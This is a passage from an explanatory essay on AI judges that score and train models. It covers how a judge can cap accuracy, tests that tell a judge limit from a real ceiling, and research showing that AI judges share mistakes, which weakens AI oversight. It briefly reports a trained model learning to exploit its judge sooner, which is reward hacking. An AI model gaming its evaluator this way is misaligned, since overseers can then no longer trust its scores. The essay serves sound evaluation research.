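| Judge with 1.5 billion values | 98 | 43 |
| Judge with 3 billion values | 78 | 59 |
| Judge with 7 billion values | 54 | 61 |
| Correct answers | – | 65 |

With the largest judge, accuracy stayed at 61 per cent, which looks like a ceiling. Basing the reward on correct answers instead raised accuracy, and a larger set of problems confirmed a gain of about 5 points. The judge was therefore limiting this model's accuracy. A model a third of the size also failed to improve under any judge, but Wang found no detectable gain with correct answers either. Its plateau looked the same under the judges but must have had some other cause, such as the short training or the model itself.

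The laboratory could run several versions of this test:

- **Mark old answers again with a better judge.** If the fifth system then scores higher than the fourth, the original judge was hiding the difference.
- **Train again with a better judge.** This can reveal abilities that the system never developed because the original judge did not reward them.
- **Use correct answers wherever they exist.** Staff can do this for arithmetic even if they cannot do it for policy advice.
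- **Weaken the judge on purpose.** If no better judge is available, the staff can check whether a worse one lowers the plateau. A clear drop would suggest that a better judge might raise it.

Kenton and colleagues tried the last of these by preventing the judge from reasoning at length. Their trained model began to exploit the judge sooner, but accuracy nearly recovered when they let the model answer its critic.

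The staff should mark all five systems with the same judge, whichever test they use. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) asked AI judges to flag solutions that reached an answer by a shortcut instead of the skill the problem was meant to test. On the same 300 solutions, a Gemini model flagged 26.4 per cent, a Claude model 25.8 per cent and GPT-5.2 46.4 per cent. Changing judges between the fourth and fifth systems could therefore create an apparent plateau or hide a real one. The judges also tended to miss shortcuts on problems they could not solve.

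### Judges that make the same mistakes

If accuracy rises after a change of judge, the earlier plateau was not the system's ceiling. If it doesn't rise, the new judge may miss the same faults as the old one. Suppose two judges each miss 20 per cent of faulty answers. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same fault in only 4 per cent of faulty answers. But if the second judge misses three-quarters of the faults that the first one misses, that figure is 15 per cent, so adding the second judge helps very little.

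AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. With three wrong options and no shared tendencies, this would happen a third of the time. The overlap was substantially greater among accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same basic design.

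*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. If that trend continues, agreement between AI judges will become weaker evidence as people rely on it more. If two very capable systems both failed to think of a better design, that would be weaker evidence of a ceiling than the same failure by two less capable but more varied systems that had searched equally well.

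Choosing a different kind of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models built to make decisions, and found that their mistakes overlapped even when the models came from different companies. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Shared training data might explain this, but so might unclear marking rules or disagreement among the people whose marks served as the standard.

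The debate experiments are also limited as evidence about people supervising superhuman systems. Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and trained model had similar designs and training, and that a much wider gap between the two might bring different kinds of failure.

If the fifth system stayed at 94 per cent under judges from three companies, the judges could still be the cause, since they might all reject the same correct answers. The staff would need someone to work out the disputed questions independently.
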